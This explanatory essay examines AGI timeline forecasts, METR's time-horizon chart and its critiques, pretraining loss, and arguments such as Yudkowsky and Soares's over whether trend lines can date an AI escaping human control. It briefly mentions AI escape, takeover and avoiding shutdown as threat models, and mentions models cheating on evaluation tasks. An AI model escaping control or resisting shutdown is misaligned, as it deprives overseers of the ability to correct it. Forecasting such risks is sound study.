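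The institute's post gives a date from the public only for a nearer milestone, when a model can complete software tasks that would take a skilled person eight hours, with an 80% success rate. The median member of the public expected this by 2037, while experts said 2030 and superforecasters said 2028. The milestone is based on a model's time horizon, the length of task it can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long a skilled person would need. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, estimates this for each leading model.

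The institute repeated a question from the summer of 2025 about how important AI would be by 2040. It used a scale on which credit cards are a 7, electricity is an 8, agriculture is a 9 and the rise of humans is a 10. In nine months the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06, the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89 and the public's from 7.18 to 7.25. About three-quarters of the people who answered both times stayed within a point of their earlier answer. These changes were small, even though AI progress over the same period turned out to exceed most of the panel's forecasts.

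The panel is more worried about harm than its forecast dates for AGI might suggest. In the next wave, reported in Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert gave a 62% chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050, and the median superforecaster gave 70%. Both figures are well above the roughly 40% chance of AGI by the same date that the experts' answers imply. The panel evidently thinks AI could become seriously dangerous before AGI arrives, though such an event wouldn't require AI to escape anyone's control.

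A different group with a looser definition of AGI gives very different dates. In October 2026 the website Cybernews polled 103 people who had published or contributed to AI research. It defined AGI as a system that does a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-educated person. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports that 22% said it already existed and another 44% expected it within five years. The poll was small and conducted online, so its results are weak evidence.

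### Prediction sites and AI companies

Metaculus, a website where people post and revise forecasts, has a question about when AGI will arrive. In 2020 the median forecast was 50 years away. By January 2025 it had fallen to 2031, but over the following year it rose by two years. In February 2026 the forecasters gave a 25% chance by 2029 and a 50% chance by 2033, according to 80,000 Hours. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, also puts the central estimates of prediction markets and of models that project from computing power in the 2030s.

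The Metaculus definition is too strict in some ways and too loose in others. It requires general robotic skills, so an AI that could do any remote job might still fail it. But it doesn't require working independently for long periods or having new scientific ideas, so an AI might meet it while being unable to do most remote jobs. The people who answer also seem unusually interested in AI.

Forecasts of AGI depend heavily on who makes them, even when the definition stays the same. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 33 superforecasters for forecasts using the Metaculus definition, and their median was a 25% chance of AGI by 2048. A year later, Samotsvety, a team of very successful forecasters who had studied AI much more closely, gave about a 28% chance by 2030. ChatGPT came out between the two forecasts, so the gap of nearly two decades is probably due partly to news and partly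 to differences between the forecasters, but there is no way to tell how much each contributed.

The heads of AI companies gave the earliest dates. At the start of 2025 they said AGI would arrive in two to five years. They have an interest in saying so because they need to raise money, but they also see new models months before anyone else.

Their staff seem to share the optimism. Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026), in *The AI expectations gap*, surveyed Anthropic employees and American adults. They found that 91% of the employees, but only 39% of the public, expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. More than half of the employees also expected AI to be able to do at least 80% of their current work by then, compared with 5% of American workers. People who build AI may know more about where it is heading, or they may have joined the company because they already expected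 rapid progress. The survey can't separate those explanations, but forecasts with short deadlines can at least show whether insiders have been too optimistic so far.

### Forecasts that have come due

Only the earliest of the AGI dates above can be checked yet. But many of the same groups also made predictions about tests, prices and revenues, and by late 2026 there were enough results to compare with those predictions.

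In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament with 169 superforecasters and specialists. When the institute published *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, 38 of the 172 questions had answers. The biggest surprise was that AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. Superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance and the specialists 8.6%.

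Events with a 2.3% chance happen about once in 43 times, so that miss alone wouldn't prove much. But the tournament also had questions about three other AI tests, and AI did better on all of them than most participants had expected. Across all four, superforecasters had given the actual results an average probability of 9.7%, compared with 24.6% from the specialists. Unexpectedly rapid improvement in language models could explain all four misses, so it's fairer to treat them as one large mistake than as four separate ones.

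Another set of forecasters did much better. At the end of 2024, AI Digest asked 421 people to predict AI progress in 2025. Most had found the survey through AI Digest's newsletter or on social media. Half expected that by 2030 AI would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, so they were not a neutral sample. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares their median forecasts with the results.

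The best-known scoring of forecasts for 2026 is Benjamin Todd's *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026). Todd, who writes about AI and joined the institute's panel in August 2025, compared his own predictions and those of several other groups with what had happened by October 2026. The table combines some of his results with Epoch AI's.

| What they predicted | Forecast | Outcome |
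|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics problems | AI Digest group: 40% by end of 2025 | 41% |
| FrontierMath | Todd: 32% by end of 2026 | 40% by end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, hard programming problems | Todd: 23% by end of 2026 | 53% by end of 2025 |
| Time horizon at 80% success | Most forecasters: about 3 hours by end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
| SWE-bench Verified, software repairs | AI Digest group: 88% by end of 2025 | 81% |
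| Cybench, hacking tasks | AI Digest group: 62% by end of 2025 | 82% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | AI Digest group: $16 billion by end of 2025 | $30 billion |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Americans who call technology the country's top problem | AI Digest group: 2% by end of 2025 | 0.6% |

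Todd's forecasts for FrontierMath and LiveCodeBench Pro were higher than most of the panel's, so the typical panelist did even worse. He expected FrontierMath to reach 97% only in 2030, but it nearly reached that score more than three years early. The AI Digest group got FrontierMath almost exactly right at the end of 2024, yet most of a carefully chosen panel, asked more than half a year later, gave forecasts that were far too low.

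The panel's newer forecasts have done poorly too. When the institute opened its survey on 20 April 2026, the longest 80% time horizon on record was 1.5 hours, and experts expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, with three days of the survey still to run, METR published a result of 3.1 hours. Todd did better here. He predicted six hours by the end of the year, which seemed on track in October.

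He gives two reasons why his forecasts were too slow. AI had begun to improve faster in 2024, and he didn't know whether this would last, so he often forecast a pace halfway between the old and the new. He also misjudged how test scores rise. If progress is steady on a logarithmic scale, a score that has doubled from 2% to 4% should next double to 8%. The same step would take a score of 10% to 20%, but someone who thinks in percentage points would expect 12%. By the end of 2025 he had corrected for both mistakes, and his forecasts improved.

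Researchers at large were less accurate than Todd in forecasting AI's progress on the hardest mathematics. In December 2024, their median forecast for when AI would solve a famous open problem was about 2054.

Some forecasts were about right, and some were too fast. Most forecasters, Todd included, expected no large effect on employment or economic output by now, and he thinks they were correct. His own prediction of $225 billion in revenue for the leading AI companies by the end of 2026 may turn out too high. The company leaders were generally too optimistic, but only a little. Todd reckons that anyone who took what they said would happen in six months, and allowed six to eighteen months for it, would have done pretty well. *AI 2027*, which many readers took for science fiction when it came out, has been one of the more accurate forecasts, with events moving at 70 to 90% of the speed in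 the scenario. Its revenue figures were actually too low. (After slipping for a while, its lead author's dates have shortened again, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026).)

Todd chose which forecasts to score, and AI progressed unusually fast over the 18 months he covers, so almost any cautious forecaster would look too slow. If progress had stalled in 2025, the superforecasters would have scored better than the company leaders.

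The hacking result probably matters most for rogue AI, and even a crowd of AI enthusiasts guessed 20 points too low. Epoch AI suggests two reasons. Some forecasters assumed the test would be hard and didn't extend the existing trend. Others thought companies would avoid publishing high scores, because a model that is good at hacking invites scrutiny. The group also gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its risk rating for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from "medium" to "high" in 2025, and OpenAI did raise it. The group gave a 65% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating for model autonomy, which covers things like avoiding shutdown.

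### Correcting the next forecast

Forecasts that had already failed by 2012 predicted AI too early, while most of the recent forecasts that can be checked predicted it too late.

Past mistakes don't settle whether to move the AGI forecast earlier or later. Several of the panel's forecasts came true in half the expected time or less. If its AGI forecast is off by the same factor, halving the 24 years between the 2026 survey and the experts' date of 2050 puts AGI in 2038. But someone who had studied only the older failures could have argued just as well for a later date. Todd could correct his forecasts because he kept getting similar questions and soon learned how he had done. Forecasters get no such practice at predicting the first AGI, let alone the first loss of control.

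Forecasters' recent accuracy is also a poor guide to whose long-range views to adopt. In the 2022 tournament, accuracy on the short-term questions had almost no correlation with beliefs about the risk of human extinction. In the AI Digest survey, people who expected AI to surpass humans at everything by 2030 scored about the same as people who expected it later. This makes sense, because two people can agree about next year's benchmark scores and disagree about what those scores mean. For example, Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize, differ less over how fast models will improve on benchmarks than over how much can be inferred from benchmarks about the distance to AGI. Erdil has argued that AGI is decades away.

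The record gives good reason to distrust narrow ranges. Capable people who tried hard missed by years on questions with deadlines only one to five years away, even though they could see the current score and knew exactly what would count. An AGI forecast has a vaguer target and a much longer wait, so its error is likely to be larger. Nobody has shown the precision needed to say that AGI will certainly come by 2030 or that it certainly won't come before 2045.

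In the 2022 tournament, individual forecasters, including superforecasters, failed to beat two simple formulas, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. This was partly because many of the questions were about slow-moving quantities or unlikely events. But assuming no change would have predicted AI test scores very badly. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy a lot, but according to the Forecasting Research Institute, even the median wasn't clearly more accurate than extending the trend.

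## What do the trend lines measure, and how far can they be extended?

If skilled forecasters struggle to beat an extended trend line, it matters what the line measures. The best-known one is METR's time-horizon chart, which shows how the length of tasks that AI models can complete has grown over successive releases.

### How METR builds the chart

METR starts with a set of tasks, which numbered 228 in the version it introduced in January 2026. Most involve software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity. A typical task might be to write a function or train a classifier, and a program scores the result.

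METR then measures how long each task takes people. According to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR hires professionals with about five years' experience on average and generally gives them the same instructions and tools as the AI. It discards the failed attempts and takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so if one person needs one hour and another needs four, the task counts as two hours long. But Nguyen and Fithian (2026) report in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that METR had no usable times for 29% of the tasks, often because too few people succeeded, and relied on an expert's figure instead.

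Each AI model then attempts every task, usually six times, and METR's staff check suspicious runs for cheating. Success becomes rarer as the tasks get longer. METR summarises the pattern by fitting a logistic curve, which is S-shaped and stays between 0 and 1:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − β × log₂(t)

Here p is the model's chance of completing a task that takes a person time t. A more capable model has a higher α, and β sets how much its chances fall each time the task doubles in length. METR fits both values to the model's record of successes and failures. At p = 50% the left side is zero, so the 50% time horizon is 2^(α/β). At p = 80% the left side is about 1.39, which gives a shorter horizon of 2^((α − 1.39)/β).

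A model's time horizon can be much shorter when a higher success rate is required. When METR first tested Claude Opus 4.5, its horizon was 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% success but only 27 minutes at 80%, as reported in The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. Those two points determine the whole curve relating success rate to task length. If that curve held at the extremes, the model's 99% horizon would be about seven seconds.

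Finally, METR plots each model's horizon against its release date on a logarithmic vertical axis. Equal distances on that axis stand for equal multiples, so steady doubling appears as a straight line. METR doesn't use release dates to estimate the horizons, so the straight line is an empirical finding.

A two-hour horizon refers to how long the tasks take people. Models typically work several times faster on the tasks they complete. The chance of success is about even across tasks of that length, but it can be much higher or lower on any one of them. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. When METR looked at its results on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it had succeeded every time on about a third of them, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

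### Extending the line

A straight line on this chart corresponds to a simple formula:

H(t) = H₀ × 2^(t/d)

In March 2025, when METR introduced the measure, the best models had a horizon of about one hour, and METR estimated that it was doubling about every seven months. At that rate, the horizon twenty months later, in November 2026, would be 2^(20/7), or about 7 hours. With a doubling time of 3.6 months, it would be 2^(20/3.6), or about 47 hours.

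*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, METR's November update (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), reported horizons of up to 27 hours and a doubling time of about 3.6 months. Going from one hour to 27 in twenty months works out at a doubling every 4.2 months. This comparison is rough because the 27-hour figure comes from new, harder tasks, and the same models might have had a different horizon on the old ones. Still, 27 hours is nearly four times the figure given by extending the original trend line to the same date.

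### Which doubling time?

The seven months came from models released between 2019 and early 2025. In January 2026, METR (2026) enlarged its task set and recalculated the trend. The answer depends on where the line starts and, for recent years, on which tasks METR used:

| Models included | Old set, 170 tasks | New set, 228 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| From 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| From 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
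| From 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The first row hardly changes partly because METR didn't retest the oldest models and reused their old results. In the other rows, the new tasks made earlier models look worse and later ones look better. Estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%. This made measured progress since 2023 considerably faster, even though the models were the same. The difference is within the margin of error. METR considers the new set of tasks an improvement but admits the two sets probably measure slightly different things.

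The starting year matters even more. A doubling time of 196 days means horizons grow about 3.6-fold in a year, and one of 89 days means about 17-fold. November's doubling time of 3.6 months, or about 110 days, means about tenfold growth in a year. It falls between the January estimates for models since 2023 and since 2024.

Progress seems to have sped up. Epoch AI found an acceleration in three of the four measures it examined, but those three mostly covered programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers. That makes it easy to train models by reinforcement learning, in which a model practises on problems and is rewarded for solving them. Companies have worked hard on these subjects, so progress elsewhere may not have sped up as much.

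METR also compared different curves and found that, for models up to March 2025, an exponential fit better than either a straight line on an ordinary scale or a hyperbola, a curve on which each doubling takes less time than the last until the horizon becomes infinite on a definite date. That comparison ended before most of the recent acceleration, so it is weak evidence about which curve fits best now. METR didn't fit an S-curve, which would eventually level off, because it had seen no sign of a slowdown. We can't tell from the chart whether a ceiling is close, because the early part of an S-curve looks like an exponential and tiny differences in the data would greatly change the estimated ceiling.

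### Running out of hard tasks

To find where a model's success rate crosses 50%, METR needs plenty of tasks that the model fails, and by early 2026 it was running short of them. Lee (2026) reports in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours. The upper end is almost four doublings above the lower, a gap that would take more than a year to cover at the November pace.

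In January 2026, METR raised the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31, which narrowed the ranges around its estimates. For Claude Opus 4.5, the top of the range fell from 4.4 to 2.3 times the central estimate. But METR had timed people on only 5 of those 31 tasks and estimated the times for the rest. In May, when it added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to the chart, it warned that any measurement above 16 hours was unreliable.

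Longer tasks are the obvious remedy, and the November update includes them, but they are expensive to time. Having two people do each of fifty 32-hour tasks takes 3,200 hours of skilled work, even if nobody gives up.

The line may also not stay straight on longer tasks. Nguyen and Fithian, statisticians at Berkeley, reanalysed METR's data without assuming that each doubling in length makes a task harder by the same amount. They found that this was mostly true, but that tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes were all about equally hard for AI. A model could therefore go from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one with much less improvement than it would need to go from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold jumps.

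The same thing could happen with longer tasks. Suppose a month-long task is barely harder for an AI than a week-long one, because any AI that can keep a project on track for a week can do so for a month. A slightly better model would then jump from one to the other, and the line would shoot up. If month-long tasks need some new skill instead, the line could go flat while models kept improving. Nguyen and Fithian say nobody can know in advance which stretches will be flat or steep.

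They don't dispute the past growth, though. They also calculated a general ability score for each model without converting it into human time, and after rescaling, these scores were almost identical to METR's estimates. This suggests that the chart tracks something real about these tasks, even where "hours" is a poor name for it.

### Few testers and tidy tasks

In *Against the METR graph*, Nathan Witkin argues that the chart shows almost nothing about whether AI will soon replace workers or become dangerous. Among other objections, he says METR timed a very small and unrepresentative group of people, drawn largely from its own circle. With around four attempts per task, one unusually quick person can greatly change the time recorded for a task.

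Errors in the human times affect the horizons more than the trend. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a blogger writing as ErnestScribbler (2026) reran the analysis with realistic uncertainty about those times. An error as large as the typical difference between two testers could make every horizon 2.3 times too long or too short. Counting people's failed attempts, which METR ignores, would raise the horizons by 28 to 47%. Yet the doubling time never changed by more than 10%, because an error that affects all tasks equally shifts the line up or down without changing its slope. At the November pace, an error of a factor of 2.3 would change the date at which AI reaches a given horizon by only about four months.

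An error that grows with task length would change the slope of the trend line. For example, if METR gave its hardest tasks to its best testers, those tasks would look shorter than they are. ErnestScribbler couldn't test for this without more data and has asked METR for it.

Witkin's other main complaint is that the tasks are unrealistic, which METR had already acknowledged. A program must be able to score them, so they leave little room for judgement. None involves working with or competing against other agents, few require careful use of a scarce resource, and very few have severe consequences for a mistake. METR also says its times are for somebody new to the project, such as a freelancer, and that an employee who knows the code would often be much faster. In its follow-up work, AI agents did substantially worse when METR judged their work as a whole instead of relying on automatic scores.

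METR found similar exponential growth in several of the other subjects it tried, although the time horizons themselves were very different. A time horizon means little where the time a person needs for a task is a poor guide to whether an AI will succeed. Nguyen and Fithian point out that it was a poor guide for questions about videos, and that other researchers found the same for a broad range of economically useful tasks.

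The November update includes tasks that call for more judgement. In one, METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Sayash Kapoor welcomed the new tasks and wasn't surprised by the results.

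### Half the time

Gary Marcus objects to the 50% bar because most businesses have little use for a worker who fails half their tasks, at least if nobody is checking. METR replies that it also publishes the 80% horizon, which has grown at a very similar rate. It doesn't publish a 99% horizon because that would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few faulty tasks could ruin the estimate.

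Repeated attempts only partly make up for a 50% success rate. If attempts were independent, three would give an 87.5% chance of at least one success. But Nguyen and Fithian found that in 83% of cases a model either succeeded on every run of a task or failed on every run, compared with about 60% if the runs had been independent. The 50% horizon therefore somewhat overstates what the models can do.

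### Nine minutes at Google

The most serious challenge comes from data on how AI companies use their own models. OpenAI published such figures in September 2026 and updated them in November, and Google DeepMind released a similar chart. In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, the writer Ramez Naam calculates that models succeed 80% of the time on real tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. He had already raised the OpenAI figure to allow for impossible or ambiguous requests and faulty tools. Estimates based on METR's chart are 33 times longer than OpenAI's figure and 41 times longer than Google's.

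Some of this gap was predictable. Specialists who know a project can be up to ten times faster than METR's testers, so a task that METR rates at five hours might take one of them half an hour. That could explain a factor of ten, leaving a factor of a little more than three unexplained at OpenAI. Messy instructions and work that no program can score might well account for the rest.

Forecasts depend on whether the gap is constant. If it is, METR's line still gives the right growth rate, and real work lags by about a year and a half, because a factor of 33 is about five doublings at 3.6 months each. But if real-work horizons are growing more slowly, as Naam argues, the lag gets longer every year and METR's doubling time is the wrong one to use. At OpenAI, the 80% horizon grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than an extension of METR's line would imply.

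That is a problem for anyone using the chart to predict automation, though five months at one company is little evidence of a trend. The mix of tasks could also have changed. Staff who trust a model more may give it harder and vaguer work, which would hold down its success rate even as the model improved. METR's fixed set of tasks avoids that problem, but the tasks are artificial.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

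A forecaster who doesn't want to depend on METR's tasks can use Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index*, which combines many benchmarks into a single scale. It uses item-response theory, a statistical method that examiners use to compare pupils who sat different exams. The method estimates each model's ability and each benchmark's difficulty by finding the values that best explain all the scores together. Epoch AI can therefore compare two models that took different tests, as long as other models' results link those tests, and can add harder benchmarks when the old ones become too easy.

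METR uses a closely related method, but it ties its scale to human working time. Epoch AI doesn't, so its index can include many more kinds of test. However, the index's points have no everyday meaning, so a five-point gain shows that a model is better but not what it can now do.

Some forecasters translate the points into hours. In METR's sample, five points went with roughly one doubling of the 80% time horizon, so a gain of ten points would mean roughly a fourfold increase. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) found that Anthropic's internal version of the index had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. Benjamin Todd made a similar conversion from that version and estimated that the most powerful available models could complete tasks of 30 to 40 hours, not far from the 27 hours that METR measured.

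The agreement between the two lines suggests that the arithmetic is sound, but it doesn't show that either line reflects how well models do real work. Like METR's tasks, benchmarks favour problems with clear answers that a computer can mark. If models are better at those problems than at other work, both lines will be too high for the same reason. The conversion from points to hours also assumes that the past relationship between them will hold for models more capable than any in the sample.

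### Pretraining loss

OpenAI published a very different kind of measurement on 22 November 2026. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that all developers track how well their models predict text. Models learn this skill in pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, before developers turn them into assistants.

The model reads a text in small pieces called tokens, and before each one it gives a probability to every possible next token. The loss is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. Perfect prediction would give a loss of zero. A loss of 0.99 means the model typically gave the right token a probability of about 37%, and a loss of 0.76 means about 47%. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, so it falls from about 2.7 to 2.1 when the loss falls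 from 0.99 to 0.76.

OpenAI measured this on its own code, which it had kept out of the training data. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, and the newest models are below 0.8. The decline was uneven. Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 differed little, though they came out almost three years apart. The loss then began to fall quickly with GPT-5.3. According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*, OpenAI attributes the steep fall in 2026 mainly to long-term investment in research and computing power, and only partly to automation.

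During the flat years, the time-horizon line kept climbing. METR estimates a time horizon of under 4 minutes for GPT-4 and 214 minutes for GPT-5, about sixty times as long. At the end of 2025, a forecaster who correctly read only the pretraining loss would have thought that OpenAI had been stuck since GPT-4, while one who correctly read only the time horizons would have seen rapid exponential growth.

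The difference comes from what developers do after pretraining, especially teaching models to reason at length before they answer. This makes a model far more capable without improving its loss. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* tries to measure the effect in downloadable models. Among models with the same loss, scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index still rose about half as fast (35 to 75%) as for the best open models overall. Ivanov isn't sure that the result carries over to the leading companies' closed models.

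The loss figures may be flawed too. OpenAI changed the way it cuts text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and it isn't clear that the published numbers are adjusted for this. If the new tokens are longer, each one is harder to predict, which could hide some progress in the years when the curve looks flat. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the whole curve's shape could be an artefact. Mowshowitz doubts it, but OpenAI concedes that the amount of test data was small. Microsoft has since reported a loss of 0.819 for its MAI-2 Base model, using OpenAI's test data and the same tokens, so at least some comparisons between companies are possible.

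This line is particularly hard to extend. Text is never fully predictable, so the loss must stop falling somewhere above zero, and nobody knows where. *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (The Vanguard USA, 2026) reports that Pachocki's post lists this unknown limit as a weakness, and also that a given loss doesn't correspond to any particular task. OpenAI's models began producing groundbreaking mathematics at a loss of about 0.76, but it had not been obvious beforehand that they would do so at that level. Pachocki expects further major abilities between 0.68 and 0.7 but doesn't know what they will be, so even a perfect forecast of next year's loss wouldn't tell us which abilities would come with it.

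### How far ahead

The effect of extending a line too far is easiest to see with METR's chart. Starting from 27 hours in November 2026, and counting 2,000 hours as a working year, the two doubling times give these horizons:

| Date | Doubling every 7 months | Doubling every 3.6 months |
|---|---|---|
| November 2027 | 89 hours | 272 hours |
| November 2031 | 5 working years | 1,400 working years |

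After one year the two forecasts differ by a factor of three, which is no larger than the uncertainty about some individual models' horizons today. After five years they differ by a factor of more than 270. By November 2046, even the slower rate gives a horizon of nearly 300 million working years.

A number like that has no sensible meaning. METR counts work as one long task only if people can't easily split it into separate pieces, so a thousand one-hour mathematics problems are still one-hour tasks. People complete projects that take thousands of years of labour by dividing them up. Nobody could time a person on a task that long either. The scale would stop being useful long before 2046, whether or not AI kept improving.

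It is reasonable to extend the line by about a year, because the tasks will still resemble those METR has tested, the choice of doubling time makes a tolerable difference, and the forecast can soon be checked against new results. A fair forecast for November 2027 is a 50% horizon of roughly 90 to 270 hours on well-specified software tasks, with some chance of a result outside that range if progress changes pace or METR changes its tasks again. A company could use this forecast to decide how difficult next year's tests need to be. It could not use it to predict when an AI might escape human control, because nobody knows what horizon that would require.

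## Why does no point on the line mark the loss of control?

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares think the same problem affects every trend line in AI. In *Can we use past progress to extrapolate when we’ll build smarter-than-human AI?*, they accept that a line that has been straight for many years will often stay straight for another year or two. Their objection is that nobody knows what an AI at a given point on the line will be able to do. The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

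1. Extending a trend line gives the value that some measured quantity, such as the time horizon, will have on a future date.
2. To get from there to the date of an event, a forecaster needs the threshold, the value at which the event becomes possible.
3. Nobody knows the threshold for an AI that could defeat human control, and the only way to find it is to run the AI and see.
4. So extending the line doesn't give a date for loss of control.

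Yudkowsky and Soares write about an AI that could kill everyone, but their argument applies equally to one that could only escape.

The argument depends mostly on premise 3. The example given for it is perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. The claim that nobody can tell in advance which level of perplexity goes with which level of skill at chess is probably too strong. Someone could have ten models play chess, plot their ratings against their perplexity and make a decent guess about an eleventh. But this method needs past cases, and no AI has ever escaped human control for good. Every model on the line so far is below the threshold, so the data can't show how much higher the threshold is.

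Nobody knows the threshold for losing control. That could mean only that the exact value is unknown, or that nobody can estimate it to within a factor of a million. Forecasters can't give an exact date in either case. But if they can put the threshold within a range, they can read a range of dates off the trend line, and that range may be narrow enough to be useful.

### A work-month, a work-year or a century

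Suppose an AI could defeat human control once its 50% time horizon reached some threshold T. Starting from the 27 hours that METR reported in November 2026, with a doubling time of d months, the wait in months is:

wait = d × log₂(T / 27)

| Threshold | Doubling every 3.6 months | Doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| A work-month (167 hours) | 9 months | 18 months |
| A work-year (2,000 hours) | 22 months | 43 months |
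| A hundred work-years | 46 months | 90 months |

These dates range from around September 2027 to May 2034. Nobody has a good argument for choosing one row over another, so the table supports Yudkowsky and Soares.

The argument also has a weakness. The highest threshold is 1,200 times the lowest, yet at the faster pace the dates are only about three years apart. Growth is so fast that a tenfold mistake about the threshold moves the date by just one year, or by two at the slower pace. A forecaster who is very unsure of the required horizon can still get a fairly narrow range of dates, provided the growth continues and some horizon is enough for loss of control.

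The time horizon may be the wrong quantity for dating a loss of control, in which case no point on the line marks one. METR's tasks don't involve anyone working against the AI, whereas an AI trying to escape would face people who notice what it is doing and change their defences. A model might manage a software project that would take a person a hundred years and still get caught trying to escape.

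The threshold might instead be infinite, meaning that the AI has to beat people at tasks of every length. An exponential curve never reaches infinity. The AI Futures Project expects AI to get there eventually, so it prefers a curve on which each doubling is quicker than the last. If the next doubling takes 3.6 months and each one after that takes 10% less time, the doublings add up to 3.6 / (1 − 0.9), or 36 months, and the horizon becomes infinite in late 2029. If each takes 5% less, this happens in late 2032. Yet even a 10% speed-up would shorten the second doubling by only 11 days, too little to detect in METR's data.

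### Looking for the threshold in biology

Before forecasters extrapolated time horizons, they extrapolated computing power, using an estimate of the human brain's as the threshold. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec estimated that the brain performs about 10¹³ operations a second. He predicted human-level AI by around 2010, when he expected supercomputers to match that figure. They matched it in 2008, but human-level AI didn't follow.

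Ajeya Cotra made a much more thorough attempt for Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds AI safety work. Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, estimated how much computation it would take to train "transformative AI", which would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Her main method used this formula:

training computation = F × H × K × P^α

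F is the number of operations the model performs per second when running at human speed, which Cotra put at about 10¹⁶. P is the number of adjustable values in the model, about 3 × 10¹⁴. K and α come from experiments on how much training data larger models need. H is the "horizon length", roughly how long the model must act before it can get feedback on its performance. It is different from METR's time horizon. Cotra thought H could be anything from one second to several years. Because H multiplies everything else, going from one second to three years multiplies the compute needed for training by about a hundred million.

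She also considered three other ways to get a threshold from biology, and gave each a weight:

| What training would have to match | Operations needed | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| A brain-sized neural network, for various values of H | 10³¹ to 10³⁸ | 65% |
| The computing a human brain does while growing up | 10²⁴ | 5% |
| A model with as many adjustable values as the human genome | 10³³ | 10% |
| All the computing done by animals during evolution | 10⁴¹ | 10% |

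Epoch AI explains that the remaining 10% covers the possibility that all these figures are far too low. Scott Alexander went through the arithmetic in Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* (2022). To estimate evolution's computation, Cotra multiplied 10¹⁶ seconds by 10²⁰ animals alive at any moment and by 10⁵ operations a second for each animal. She used 10⁵ because nearly all animals are nematode worms.

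The largest figure in the table is 17 orders of magnitude above the smallest, and each figure had its own uncertainty. Cotra told the podcast AXRP (2021) that the full range covered about 22 orders of magnitude. She assumed that usable computing power, allowing for better algorithms, would grow about 3.6-fold a year. At that rate, growing by 22 orders of magnitude takes about 40 years. Her final forecast was correspondingly wide, with a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100.

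### Twenty watts

Yudkowsky (2021), in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, thought the whole approach was worthless. He argued that the date of AGI depends on how much computing power is available, how much researchers know about building minds, and how much computing power they would need with that knowledge. The available computing power makes a neat graph, but knowledge is much harder to graph, and hardly anyone has any idea how much computing power is needed.

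He illustrated this with a joke law that the minimum IQ needed to destroy the world falls by one point every 18 months. Even if aliens confirmed that the law was exactly true, people would know that the problem was getting worse, but not when it would become an emergency or when the world would end, because nobody knows today's minimum.

Cotra had tried to deal with this by averaging several estimates and giving wide ranges. Yudkowsky replied that combining several bad methods doesn't make a good one. He pointed out that a brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody concludes that AGI will arrive once computers can draw 20 watts, because computers use electricity too differently from brains for the comparison to be useful. He thought they would use computation just as differently, and that people took comparisons of computation seriously only because they understood computation in brains less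 well.

Holden Karnofsky, who ran Open Philanthropy, answered that he would take watts seriously if the evidence were similar. If AI systems kept improving as they used more power, and reached roughly insect-like abilities at roughly an insect's power consumption, then human power consumption would be worth a look. It seems right to trust any yardstick more if it has worked on smaller cases, but Cotra's smaller cases were weak. One compared a StarCraft-playing AI with a honeybee, and Alexander couldn't see how anyone would judge whether they were equally impressive.

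Alexander's own parody imagines a Victorian who wants to know when people will build spaceships. The Moon travels through space, so he assumes a spaceship must be as big as the Moon, which he takes to be 350 kilometres across. The largest ship of 1858 was about 200 metres long, and ship lengths were doubling every 18 years or so, which puts the first spaceship in 2052. His threshold is precise and his trend line is good, but a ship's size doesn't determine whether it can reach space.

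### What went wrong with the forecast

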